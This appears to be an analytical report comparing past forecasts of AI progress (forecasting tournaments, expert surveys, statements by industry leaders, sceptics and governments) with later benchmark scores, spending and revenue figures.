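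A broader test suggests that Metaculus users were too cautious about benchmarks but not about AI in general. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 111 questions that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, of which 69 had clear answers by June 2023. For each of these, Prieto found the percentile of the crowd's final distribution at which the true answer fell. If the crowd was unbiased, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100.

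Over all 69 questions, they were, but benchmark results tended to fall high in the crowd's distributions, while computing power and the number of research papers tended to fall low. Economic indicators, such as the market value of technology companies, also fell slightly low, though this could have been chance. When the crowd expected too much, its errors were large, with the outcome below its 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th.

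Prieto put little weight on the contrast. Some of the computing questions were about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and six-month counts of new papers depend on conference deadlines. The crowd's forecasts were also not very good overall, despite the prize money. About 70% of them beat a forecaster who treated every value in the range as equally likely, and their average logarithmic score was 0.70, against 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus, where higher is better.

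### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT was larger and more elaborate. Its 80 superforecasters and 89 experts first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put them in online groups of only superforecasters or only experts, and later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, as described in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*. Participants could revise their forecasts during the tournament. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the incentives rewarded accurate predictions and written arguments that made other people's predictions more accurate.

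Forecasting stopped on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The participants knew about Minerva by the end, but the superforecasters may not have known about it when they made their first forecasts of the MATH score for 2024, which had a 95th percentile of only 55%. Steinhardt notes that the experts did better at that stage, perhaps only because they had already heard of Minerva.

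Once the outcomes were known, the Forecasting Research Institute calculated the probability each group had assigned to them. QuALITY, one of the tests, consists of questions about long passages of text.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score reached | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
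| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by much more. If the four outcomes had been independent, the experts' forecasts would imply a 1-in-500 chance of all four occurring, and the superforecasters' forecasts a chance of about 1 in 32,000. These odds exaggerate how surprising the results were, because the outcomes were closely related. A model that is better at mathematics and reading will do well on all four. Each group's four errors are better described as one large misjudgment of the speed of progress.

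The experts' uncertainty is harder to judge because the sources differ. Steinhardt gives their 95th percentile for MATH as 95%, almost exactly the end-of-2024 record. This implies that they gave a score that high little more than a 5% chance, but the institute reports 21.4%. The institute may have used a different result or combined the individual forecasts differently. Either way, the experts expected a score of about 80%, and their range only just included the record.

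Before these results were in, Steinhardt had ranked Metaculus and himself first, followed by the XPT experts, the XPT superforecasters and Hypermind. A 2026 review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, repeats the main points of that ranking as evidence about who is well calibrated. The ranking is weak evidence for this because the places of Metaculus and Steinhardt depend on only two questions, and because Steinhardt had to score the XPT groups against a later Metaculus forecast, as the answers for 2024 did not exist yet. The institute's figures have since confirmed that the experts beat the superforecasters on AI benchmarks.

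Steinhardt also changed his mind about experts. In 2022, he had thought they underestimated progress even more than other forecasters did, but this impression came from hallway conversations. He suspects that experts do better when they have to write down numbers and have money at stake.

### Spending on the largest AI experiment

On spending, the superforecasters' median was $35 million for the compute in the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024. According to Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, estimates by Epoch AI showed that a developer had already spent more than this by 2023. Hadshar compares the forecast with one by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, who in 2020 had expected a training run costing $1 billion by 2025. (She became less confident of this in 2022.)

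In 2023, Cotra's figure looked far too high because Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of the most expensive training run so far was less than a tenth of it. However, her deadline was still two years away. The superforecasters' figure had already proved wrong, which Hadshar found striking because they had made their forecast after Cotra's and for an earlier date.

Many XPT participants reached their figure by estimating what the largest training runs cost at the time and multiplying by a modest factor. Some teams thought that costs had been stable at around $10 million for years. Others argued that companies were cutting costs, or that a shortage of text would keep models small. Discussion mostly moved the forecasts in the wrong direction. The experts started with much higher figures than the superforecasters and then lowered them, while the superforecasters raised theirs only slightly.

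The long-range forecasts were similarly cautious. The superforecasters' medians imply that spending on the largest experiment would double every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050, when it would reach about $300 million. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* notes that neither group's 90% interval for spending growth overlapped with the 80% interval that Epoch AI had derived from past trends. The participants' caution is partly understandable, since nobody outside OpenAI knew in October 2022 what GPT-4 was costing.

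On a related question about the price of computing, some participants used data so old that the lowest price they predicted for the future was higher than the lowest price already available.

### Why the two groups were equally accurate overall

The experts led on the AI questions but not across all 38 resolved questions. The gap between the most and least accurate groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have placed them at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

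Only a few of the 38 questions were about AI benchmarks, and on green technology the experts made larger errors than the superforecasters. The experts expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts' median forecast for the carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air was 0.60 million tonnes a year and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

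In both fields, the specialists expected more change than the generalists did, and they were right about AI but wrong about climate technology. Too few questions have resolved to tell whether AI experts understood something the superforecasters missed, or whether people who work on a technology tend to expect a lot from it and AI happened to be the field where they were right.

The typical participant, whether expert or superforecaster, also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute gives two reasons. Many of the questions were about rare events, such as attacks with biological weapons, which did not happen, so forecasters who gave them even a small chance scored slightly worse each time. Many others were about quantities that change slowly and continued on their existing trends.

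Taking the median of everyone's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median forecast was probably more accurate than simply predicting no change, though the evidence is weak. It was not more accurate than extrapolating the trend.

But neither rule would necessarily have worked on the AI benchmarks. After Minerva, the no-change rule would have predicted about 50% on MATH for 2024, much worse than the experts' 80%. Before Minerva, it would have predicted 7%. A straight line from 6.9% in August 2021 to 50.3% in June 2022 reaches 100% by mid-2023, which is too high even as a rough guide. Forecasters have to choose which trend to extend and on what scale, and the institute's overall result gives little guidance on how to do that for a new benchmark.

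### Forecasts for 2025

Some forecasts made at the end of 2024 appear to have been better, perhaps because forecasters had learned from these misses. The best evidence is a survey in which AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Epoch AI published an analysis of the results.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
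|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning research (1 = a strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software problems, checked by people | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

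The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Forecasters underestimated scores on Cybench and OSWorld, and overestimated them on SWE-bench Verified. Some had argued that AI companies would not want to publish high Cybench scores, because these would suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks.

While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a new reasoning model that raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24% and the SWE-bench Verified record to 71.7%. The organisers added the new scores several weeks after opening the survey, so people who answered late had a much better starting point for their forecasts.

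The participants were also far from typical. The AI Digest found most of them through its newsletter and its posts on X, and half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. They may have done well because the survey attracted people who already believed in fast progress, rather than because forecasters in general had improved. Within the survey, though, those who expected such machines after 2030 scored slightly better than those who expected them sooner, by a margin small enough to be chance.

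Forecasters did less well on questions about OpenAI's ratings of its models' dangerous abilities. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, 65% for a similar rise in the autonomy rating, and 30% for a rise from medium to high in the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. The average Brier penalty was 0.26, about what someone would get by answering 50% every time.

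The largest miss was on the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was several months out of date. The true figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold from there. A forecaster who started from the true figure and expected revenue to triple would still have predicted only $19.2 billion. Forecasters overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name it as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did.

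Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she was somewhat too optimistic on almost every benchmark, which shows that forecasters do not always underestimate benchmark progress. The exception was FrontierMath. She had registered her forecast on 13 December 2024, a week before o3 arrived. Her revenue forecast, about $17 billion, was far too low.

### Forecasts for 2026

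In January 2026, Cotra predicted that by December the best model would have a 50% time horizon of 24 hours on the measure developed by the research group METR. This means it would complete half of the software tasks that take a human 24 hours. The record was then 4 hours and 49 minutes. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* that her forecast had looked clearly too conservative by early March.

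She had also been about 80% confident that AI would not be able to write a paper worthy of a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal by the end of the year. By the middle of the year, she thought this prediction had already proved wrong, but on a closer look she found the case more ambiguous.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, reviewed 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. The review includes Todd's own forecasts, several of which he made in August 2025 on a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute.

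| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
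| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved such a problem in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

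Todd's article needs some discounting because he scored the forecasts in October 2026, when many of the deadlines were still two months off. A forecast of a record can prove too low at any time before its deadline, but it can't be judged too high until the deadline has passed, so an early count makes underestimates look more common. His own revenue forecast, a median of $225 billion for the end of 2026, may yet prove too high. He also notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP and employment so far. Still, the early count can't explain the misses on mathematics and programming, which are far too large.

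The two sets of forecasts for FrontierMath show how much predictions depend on who makes them. In August 2025, Todd, who was more optimistic than most of his panel, predicted 32% for the end of 2026. About eight months earlier, the AI Digest's volunteers had predicted 40% for the end of 2025.

### Why forecasters expected too little

Many of the errors look like anchoring, the tendency to start from a known figure and adjust too little. XPT participants applied a modest multiplier to current costs, and the AI Digest's forecasters multiplied a revenue figure that was already old. Hypermind displayed current scores next to its questions, and one participant, commenting on Steinhardt's review, suspected that this lowered the forecasts of less informed participants. But anchoring cannot be the whole explanation, because the same XPT participants expected far too much of hydrogen and carbon capture,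 which were also starting from very low levels.

The scale on which people think about scores may matter more. Todd says he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. One way to account for this is to convert each score into odds, the share of questions a model gets right divided by the share it gets wrong. If the odds improve steadily, the scores follow an S-shaped curve.

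The Hypermind crowd forecast that accuracy on MATH would rise from 6.9% in August 2021 to 52% in June 2025, which implies that the odds of a correct answer would double about once a year. The odds actually doubled more than twice a year, on average, through January 2025, when accuracy reached 94.8%. The crowd therefore predicted the right kind of curve but less than half the actual rate of growth.

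This way of thinking would have helped with FrontierMath, but only if the forecaster picked the right starting point. From 2% in early December 2024 to 40% at the end of 2025, the odds doubled about five times. Nine more months at that pace gives 90% by September 2026, close to the actual 94%. Someone who started from o3's 24%, announced weeks later, would have seen just over one doubling in the year and predicted about 54%. Todd says he faced a similar choice in early 2025, when it was unclear whether a recent burst of progress would last, and that he often settled on a forecast halfway between the faster and slower trends.

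Wider intervals would have made the failures less severe. Steinhardt believes that most novices underestimate how wide a 95% interval has to be, and he set his own 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 97.5% accuracy, compared with 95% for the XPT's experts. But widening an interval doesn't correct its median, and most of the medians in these contests were also too low.

Any one contest is limited evidence of a tendency to underestimate progress, because its results may depend on very few independent events. Minerva settled the MATH question for 2022, and GPT-4, directly or with fine-tuning, settled both language questions for 2023. One participant had seen GPT-4's MMLU score months before the public and stayed out of those questions in both contests, which shows how much of the uncertainty was about a single unreleased model. The full record is stronger evidence because the underestimates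 recurred over five years, with different models, benchmarks and groups of forecasters.

People may also set forecasting questions about benchmarks whose scores are about to rise. Researchers design new tests that current models fail but future ones might pass, and developers then try to raise their models' scores. Epoch AI notes that some people's whole job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified. On LAMBADA, an older language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the test's publication. A forecaster who had looked up cases like LAMBADA in 2021 would have given a much higher chance that scores on MATH would jump suddenly.

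MATH was not an obvious choice, though. When Steinhardt's group released it, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what models could do. Progress on benchmarks is not always fast, either, as the CIFAR-10 result shows. The selection of questions may help explain why forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but not the other kinds of indicator Prieto examined. It cannot explain the errors on spending and revenue, because these are not tests designed for AI.

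## Published judgements of developers, sceptics and governments

The people whose predictions about AI reached the widest audience usually didn't state probabilities or deadlines, as participants in forecasting contests had to. Company leaders drew on their knowledge of their own plans, and sceptics argued from what they saw as the limits of the technology. Some of their claims are easy to check, but others are so vague that almost any outcome would fit them.

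### Sam Altman on the size of GPT-4

In August 2021, Andrew Feldman, chief executive of the chip company Cerebras, told WIRED that GPT-4 would have about 100 trillion parameters and was several years away. He said he had learned this from talking to OpenAI. Within weeks, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, contradicted him at an online meetup announced for 5 September (JoshuaFox, 2021, *Sam Altman at the AstralCodexTen online meetup*).

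The Decoder's *OpenAI* reports that Altman told an audience of roughly 250 people he expected GPT-4 to handle only text and to be not much larger than GPT-3, but to need far more compute. He expected most of the improvement to come from better data, algorithms and fine-tuning. He said OpenAI was not aiming for 100 trillion parameters, and he thought a model of that size was a long way off.

No recording exists of Sam Altman's Q&A. The account comes from notes that an attendee called p.b. posted on the forum LessWrong. After the moderators removed the notes, Altman told them he preferred to speak to the community in an "off the record-ish way". In a follow-up post, *Sam Altman Q&A Notes* (p.b., 2021), p.b. says that some attendees had questioned the notes' accuracy while others had supported it, and that the notes were accurate for a very short summary. The main points are probably reliable,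 but the exact wording may not be.

| Altman's expectation for GPT-4 in September 2021 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Nowhere near 100 trillion parameters | Right, according to every serious outside estimate |
| Much more compute than GPT-3 | Right, about 70 times more on Epoch AI's estimate |
| Able to handle longer texts than GPT-3's 2,048 tokens | Right, 8,192 tokens at launch |
| Not much larger than GPT-3 | Probably wrong, since outside estimates range from about 4 to 10 times larger |
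| Text only | Wrong, since GPT-4 also accepts images |

It is unclear whether Altman's inside knowledge made him more accurate about size than the public. If "not much larger" meant at most double GPT-3's size, the limit was 350 billion parameters. Erdil's estimate for GPT-4 of 1.8 trillion is five times that but only half the 3.6 trillion that the Metaculus crowd had predicted a few months earlier, which would make the crowd closer. But Li's facts test suggests about 630 billion, which would make Altman much closer. If GPT-4 is a mixture-of-experts model, as unconfirmed reports claim, its active size may also have been nearer to GPT-3's.

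These were statements about OpenAI's plans, which the company could change. It seems to have changed its plans for images. A year after the meetup, Altman was predicting multimodal models before long, and in January 2023 the New York Times reported that OpenAI had still not decided whether to release GPT-4 with image features. Altman's best forecast from the meetup was a more general one, that many people would be surprised by how much AI could improve without more parameters. Six months after the meetup, Chinchilla outperformed a model four times its size.

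The rumour that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters persisted. Search Engine Journal's *GPT-4 Is Coming* quotes Altman bluntly dismissing it in a January 2023 interview and warning that "people are begging to be disappointed and they will be." He was right about the size, but OpenAI had already finished training GPT-4 by then, so he was not making a forecast.

### "The end of the era" of giant models

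In April 2023, a month after GPT-4 came out, Altman told an audience at MIT that the era of "giant, giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways. He compared the interest in parameter counts to chip makers' race for faster clock speeds in the 1990s and 2000s. *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over* (Meyer, 2023) reports that he cared about capability and was happy to get it from a smaller model or from several small ones working together.

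Commentators disagreed about his reasons. Meyer pointed to the cost of training, reportedly $100 million for GPT-4. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI chief says age of giant AI models is ending*, Aidan Gomez, who runs OpenAI's rival Cohere, suggested that developers had realised over the previous year that their models were larger than necessary. That timing fits Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law.

For about a year and a half, Altman's remark was much more accurate than the trend lines. The Decoder later credited him with anticipating the shift to smaller models, and GPT-4o was probably one of them. But models then grew again, with GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and the largest open-weight models in 2026. His claim about "the end of the era" was therefore wrong if taken literally, or at least held for less than two years.

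In the same talk, however, Altman said that "maybe parameter count will trend up for sure", which makes his remark about size almost impossible to disprove. The remark works better as a claim about where progress would come from. Read that way, it held up well, because the reasoning models of 2024 gained more from a new kind of training than from size.

Some people also took the remark as a sign that progress would be slow. AIwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* (2023) warned that people might have to wait a long time for GPT-5. GPT-5 came out 28 months later, but OpenAI released several much stronger models in between. Altman did not give up on scaling. The Decoder's *Sam Altman says a whole generation of researchers held AI back* quotes him in 2026 as calling bets against it "quite misguided". This is consistent with his earlier remark if by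 scaling he means adding compute rather than parameters.

### Gary Marcus and the case for a wall

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the best-known argument that progress would slow in the Nautilus article *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, is the method behind all of today's foundation models. Marcus began with a failed forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the field's pioneers, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Marcus wrote that deep learning had not replaced any radiologists six years later.

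His case against relying on scale had several parts:

- Scaling laws measure how well a model predicts words, which is not the same as understanding them.
- They are observations and not laws of nature, so they could stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had.
- Research on models larger than GPT-3 had found that scale helped less with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. Google researchers had reported that larger models became more fluent but no more trustworthy.
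- Neural networks do badly in situations unlike their training data. A Tesla in self-driving mode, for example, had failed to recognise a person holding a stop sign in the middle of the road.

Marcus wanted developers to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, which uses explicit rules and variables, as ordinary software does. His best evidence was a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a game that players cannot memorise because it generates a new dungeon each time. A purely symbolic system beat the best deep learning entry by a score of three to one.

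Marcus's point about word prediction was sound, since back-tests of scaling laws show that a forecast of loss is a poor guide to any one skill. He was also right to worry about truthfulness, as models continued to produce confident falsehoods long after 2022. His evidence on reasoning was soon outdated. Less than four months after his essay, Google's Minerva, a very large language model with extra training on mathematics, scored far higher than earlier models on the MATH benchmark.

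His case for hybrid systems got some support from results on MATH. The version of GPT-4 that set the 2023 record could write and run programs, which is a way of combining a neural network with symbols. But the network wrote the programs itself, and a reasoning model that worked through the problems in text set the 2024 record.

Whether the essay as a whole was right depends on what it predicted. Marcus wrote that deep learning "may" already be running into limits and was "perhaps" near a point of diminishing returns. He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay argued scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Nothing that happened by 2024 could refute the claim about AGI. One reader of Marcus's newsletter objected that GPT-4, a significant advance, had appeared only a year after the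 essay. This is a good objection to the title and the passage on diminishing returns, but not to the claim about AGI.

### Marcus's predictions for 2024

Marcus's seven short predictions for 2024, posted in March of that year, are easier to check. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025* (Marcus), he judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for OpenAI's o3. Under a stricter reading, the results are more mixed.

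| Prediction for 2024 | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4 | Right that many would catch up, but there were probably more than ten |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | Right about GPT-5, doubtful about the advance |
| Price wars | Right: OpenAI charged a third as much per output token for GPT-4o as for GPT-4 Turbo |
| Very little lasting advantage for any company | Largely right about capability, too vague otherwise |
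| No robust solution to hallucinations (falsehoods that a model presents as fact) | Right |
| Modest lasting adoption by companies | Too vague to score |
| Modest profits, split seven to ten ways | Doubtful: OpenAI and Anthropic were losing money, and OpenAI had far more revenue than its rivals among AI start-ups |

Marcus's prediction that there would be no massive advance matters most here. He tied it to the name GPT-5, and OpenAI released nothing under that name until August 2025. But in December 2024 the company announced o3 and reported a score of about 25% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was about 2%. Marcus discounted this result because outsiders could not yet test the model, which was reasonable at the time but does not make his prediction correct.

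The predictions that clearly came true were also fairly safe. Nobody had a convincing plan for eliminating hallucinations within a year, and prices had already started to fall. Still, Marcus deserves credit for predicting that several companies would catch up with OpenAI. He expected the technology to become a cheap commodity, which partly happened in 2024.

### Bill Gates and the plateau

In October 2023, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that there were many reasons to think GPT technology had reached a plateau. According to The Decoder's *Bill Gates does not expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4*, he knew that many good people at OpenAI disagreed, and he admitted he might be wrong. His standard for a major improvement was the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he called "incredible". Earlier, in February 2023, he said that he had not expected the approach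 to scale without explicit symbolic logic until OpenAI changed his mind.

When GPT-5 arrived in August 2025, many users were disappointed. A fault in the feature that chose between its fast and slow versions made it seem less intelligent than it was. Windows Central's *Bill Gates' 2-Year Prediction* suggested that Gates might have foreseen the trouble. But users were comparing GPT-5 with o3 and other recent models, while Gates had compared it with GPT-4. He was wrong on that comparison, since o3 had far outscored GPT-4 on GPQA's science questions eight months before GPT-5 came out.

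Gates could still argue his point, because he was judging progress against the leap from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page. Perhaps no later model will seem like such a large improvement. But he also said that the technology had reached a ceiling, and the scores show that it had not.

A narrower version of the plateau claim is better supported. *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* (Newport), written after GPT-5's release, argues that companies kept making models larger after GPT-4 but saw diminishing returns. From about autumn 2024 they turned to post-training, the further training of a finished model on particular kinds of task, and their gains became narrower. Press reports in November 2024 also described a slowdown.

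Developers have shifted towards post-training, but the evidence for diminishing returns from scale is weaker than it looks. The leading public models of 2024 were probably smaller than GPT-4, so they don't show whether size still helped. GPT-4.5 is a better test, but Epoch AI roughly estimates that it used only three times as much compute as GPT-4, while GPT-4 used about 70 times as much as GPT-3. On Kaplan and colleagues' original fit, a 70-fold increase in compute lowers the loss by about 19% and a threefold increase by about 5%, so the scaling law itself predicts a much smaller improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 than from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

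The sceptics may have been right that the approach of 2020 to 2023 would become too expensive to repeat every couple of years, but they wrongly assumed that developers would have nothing to replace it with.

### What governments expected

In October 2023, the UK government called it "almost certain" that frontier models would become more capable over the next few years, as long as developers still had the data, compute, funding and skills they needed. It said it was unclear which capabilities would appear, or when.

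The forecast was correct. It was also very hard to get wrong, because a shortage of any of the four inputs would have excused a failure. The government's paper is more useful on how progress might stop. It listed four developments, at least one of which would probably have to occur for the current approach to falter:

- Even the leading companies cannot get enough compute.
- Scaling laws level off.
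- The leading companies run out of high-quality training data.
- People and businesses adopt AI more slowly, or less widely, than expected.

By the end of 2024, none of these had clearly happened. The amount of text developers were training on exceeded some researchers' earlier estimates of how much good-quality text existed, and the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had reached about $6.4 billion. The evidence on scaling laws was ambiguous.

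The government's paper said that developers were expected to train their next models with about ten times more compute than current ones, but compute grew more slowly. On Epoch AI's estimates, neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 came close to that increase. Grok 4 used about 24 times as much compute as GPT-4, but it didn't come out until July 2025. In the meantime, capability rose without the expected increase in compute.

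A discussion paper that the UK government published the same month explains this better. It argued that progress came from several sources, including better algorithms, more spending, faster chips and improvements made after the main training run, so a limit on any one of them was unlikely to stop progress overall, and rapid progress would probably continue for several years. The paper did not specifically predict reasoning models, but its argument allowed for them, unlike a forecast based only on scaling.

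The interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, published in May 2024 by a panel chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, was less definite. It reported that experts disagreed over whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, even in the near future. This was a fair description of expert opinion, but only a complete halt in progress would have contradicted it.

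More recently, the UK government has mostly avoided forecasting the pace of progress. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures in which progress slows, continues or accelerates. Officials stress that these are not predictions and give no probabilities. In the two slower scenarios, progress slows after 2028 because of obstacles much the same as those of 2023: limited compute in both, and in one also a shortage of specialised data and the limits of current designs.

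Scenarios without probabilities cannot be scored, but the outcome can still fall outside the range they cover. The Government Office for Science assumes that even in its slowest scenario, AI in 2030 will be substantially more capable than in 2026, so all of its scenarios would be wrong if progress stopped.

In one of the office's 2023 scenarios, AI still generally needs human oversight for most of the decade, until developers of open-source models build highly capable autonomous agents in the late 2020s. By June 2026, the office judged that AI systems were already operating "with high autonomy" and outperforming experts in certain fields. At least part of what officials had treated as a surprise for late in the decade had therefore happened several years sooner.

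### Eight years of graded predictions

The investor Nathan Benaich publishes the annual State of AI Report, which he at first wrote with Ian Hogarth. Each edition ends with around ten predictions for the following 12 months, which are graded in the next edition. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, the graders counted 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The success rate was 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partly right predictions.

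In *State of AI Report*, Hogarth and Benaich (2021) reviewed a 2020 prediction of "the first 10 trillion parameter dense model". They counted it as correct because Microsoft had demonstrated that it could train models with up to 32 trillion parameters, though they noted that it was unclear whether such models would learn any better than existing ones.

Counting this as a hit was generous. Microsoft had demonstrated the capacity of its training software but had not trained a useful model of that size, and no dense model with 10 trillion parameters is known even now. *AI predictions for 2027*, which lists all of State of AI Report's past predictions, omits the word "dense" from this one. Without that word, the hit is easier to defend, since the mixture-of-experts model M6-10T reached 10 trillion parameters in the month of the review.

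At least two other hits do not meet their own conditions:

- A 2021 prediction said that a small model would match the best image classifier with a tenth of the parameters. The model that earned the hit had about a fifth of the parameters and scored 89.53% against 90.88%.
- A 2022 prediction said that a leading language model would train on ten times more data than Chinchilla, proving the value of data over parameters. The evidence was an unconfirmed report that GPT-4 had used about 13 trillion tokens, which is 9.3 times as many. GPT-4 was probably also much larger than Chinchilla, so it could not prove that data mattered more than size.

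If all three were misses, the success rate would fall to 43%, or 53% with half credit. The effect on research predictions is larger. An analysis of the predictions up to 2024 gave them 63% with half credit, well ahead of hardware at 44%. With the three changes, research would also score 44%, and the apparent advantage in forecasting the technology itself would vanish. (Someone who went through the misses as critically might find a few that deserved better.)

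One forecast made in 2023 was that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. The graders marked it as a miss in 2024, with the comment "let's give it another year", and now say that it has since come true. They consider this typical, because many of their misses were right about the direction and wrong about the date. That does not excuse a missed forecast for the end of 2024, and the graders accept that predictions that come true late should count as wrong.

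Many predictions also named the wrong company or deal. Predictions about investment and geopolitics scored only 38%, against 75% for those about the industry's products and behaviour. One of the better predictions, made in 2024, was that an open model would surpass OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tests, which the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 did within months. Most of the experts the UK government consulted in 2023 had thought open models would not catch up with the leading companies. OpenAI had already announced o3 when R1 came out, so open models were still behind, but the gap was much smaller than the experts had expected.

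A success rate of about half is hard to interpret without probabilities. Benaich argues, plausibly, that a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of the predictions concern unusual events. But readers cannot tell whether he gave an event a 30% or a 90% chance, so they cannot judge his calibration. The list is still far more informative than most commentary because it includes the predictions that failed.

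### Commercial interests and vague claims

The UK government warned in 2023 that AI companies had clear incentives to keep up interest in their technology, because a reputation for powerful models attracts investment and users. It thought these incentives were "highly likely" to influence what industry figures said in public and in private. Outside experts usually could not examine the models.

The predictions about model size fit this pattern. Feldman expected models with 100 trillion parameters just as Cerebras was launching a computer for models of up to 120 trillion. NVIDIA, which also sold the hardware, made the same forecast. Altman, whose company had to pay for the hardware, expected much smaller models. OpenAI was also keeping GPT-4's size secret and benefited if people stopped asking about it.

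Forecasters' interests are a poor guide to their accuracy. Gates was advising Microsoft, OpenAI's largest shareholder, when he predicted a plateau. Speaking against the interests of a company he had founded made him seem more credible, but he was wrong. Altman had good reason to promise that GPT-5 would be smarter than GPT-4. He made this modest promise with "a high degree of scientific certainty", and he was right.

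Vague wording made these forecasts hard to judge. Gates could have said, for example, that GPT-5 would score below 60% on GPQA, and Altman could have said that no OpenAI model released before 2026 would be larger than GPT-4. Either claim would have fit in one sentence and been clearly true or false. Even forecasters who know this find it difficult to be specific every time. Benaich's rules call for a named event, a threshold and a deadline, yet "AGI 2027" is the full text of one of the nine predictions in the 2026 edition.

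## Measured capability gains in 2024 and after

At the start of 2024, GPT-4 was still the most capable public model, ten months after its release. By the end of the year, several released models were well ahead of it, and OpenAI had announced another, o3, but had not yet released it to the public.

### Scores on four hard benchmarks

Four benchmarks still had plenty of room for improvement:

- GPQA Diamond is a selection of 198 of GPQA's graduate-level science questions.
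- SWE-bench Verified, from August 2024, has 500 real software problems that people have checked.
- ARC-AGI consists of puzzles. A model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid.
- FrontierMath, from November 2024, has unpublished mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days.

| Model | Date in 2024 | Released in 2024? | GPQA Diamond | SWE-bench Verified | ARC-AGI | FrontierMath |
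|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | February | Yes | 50.4% | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | May | Yes | 53.6% | 33.2% | 5% | under 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June | Yes | 59.4% | 33.4% | 14% | – |
| o1-preview | September | Yes | 73.3% | 41.3% | 18% | under 2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, updated | October | Yes | 65.0% | 49.0% | – | under 2% |
| o1 | 17 December | Yes | 75.7% | 48.9% | 32% | – |
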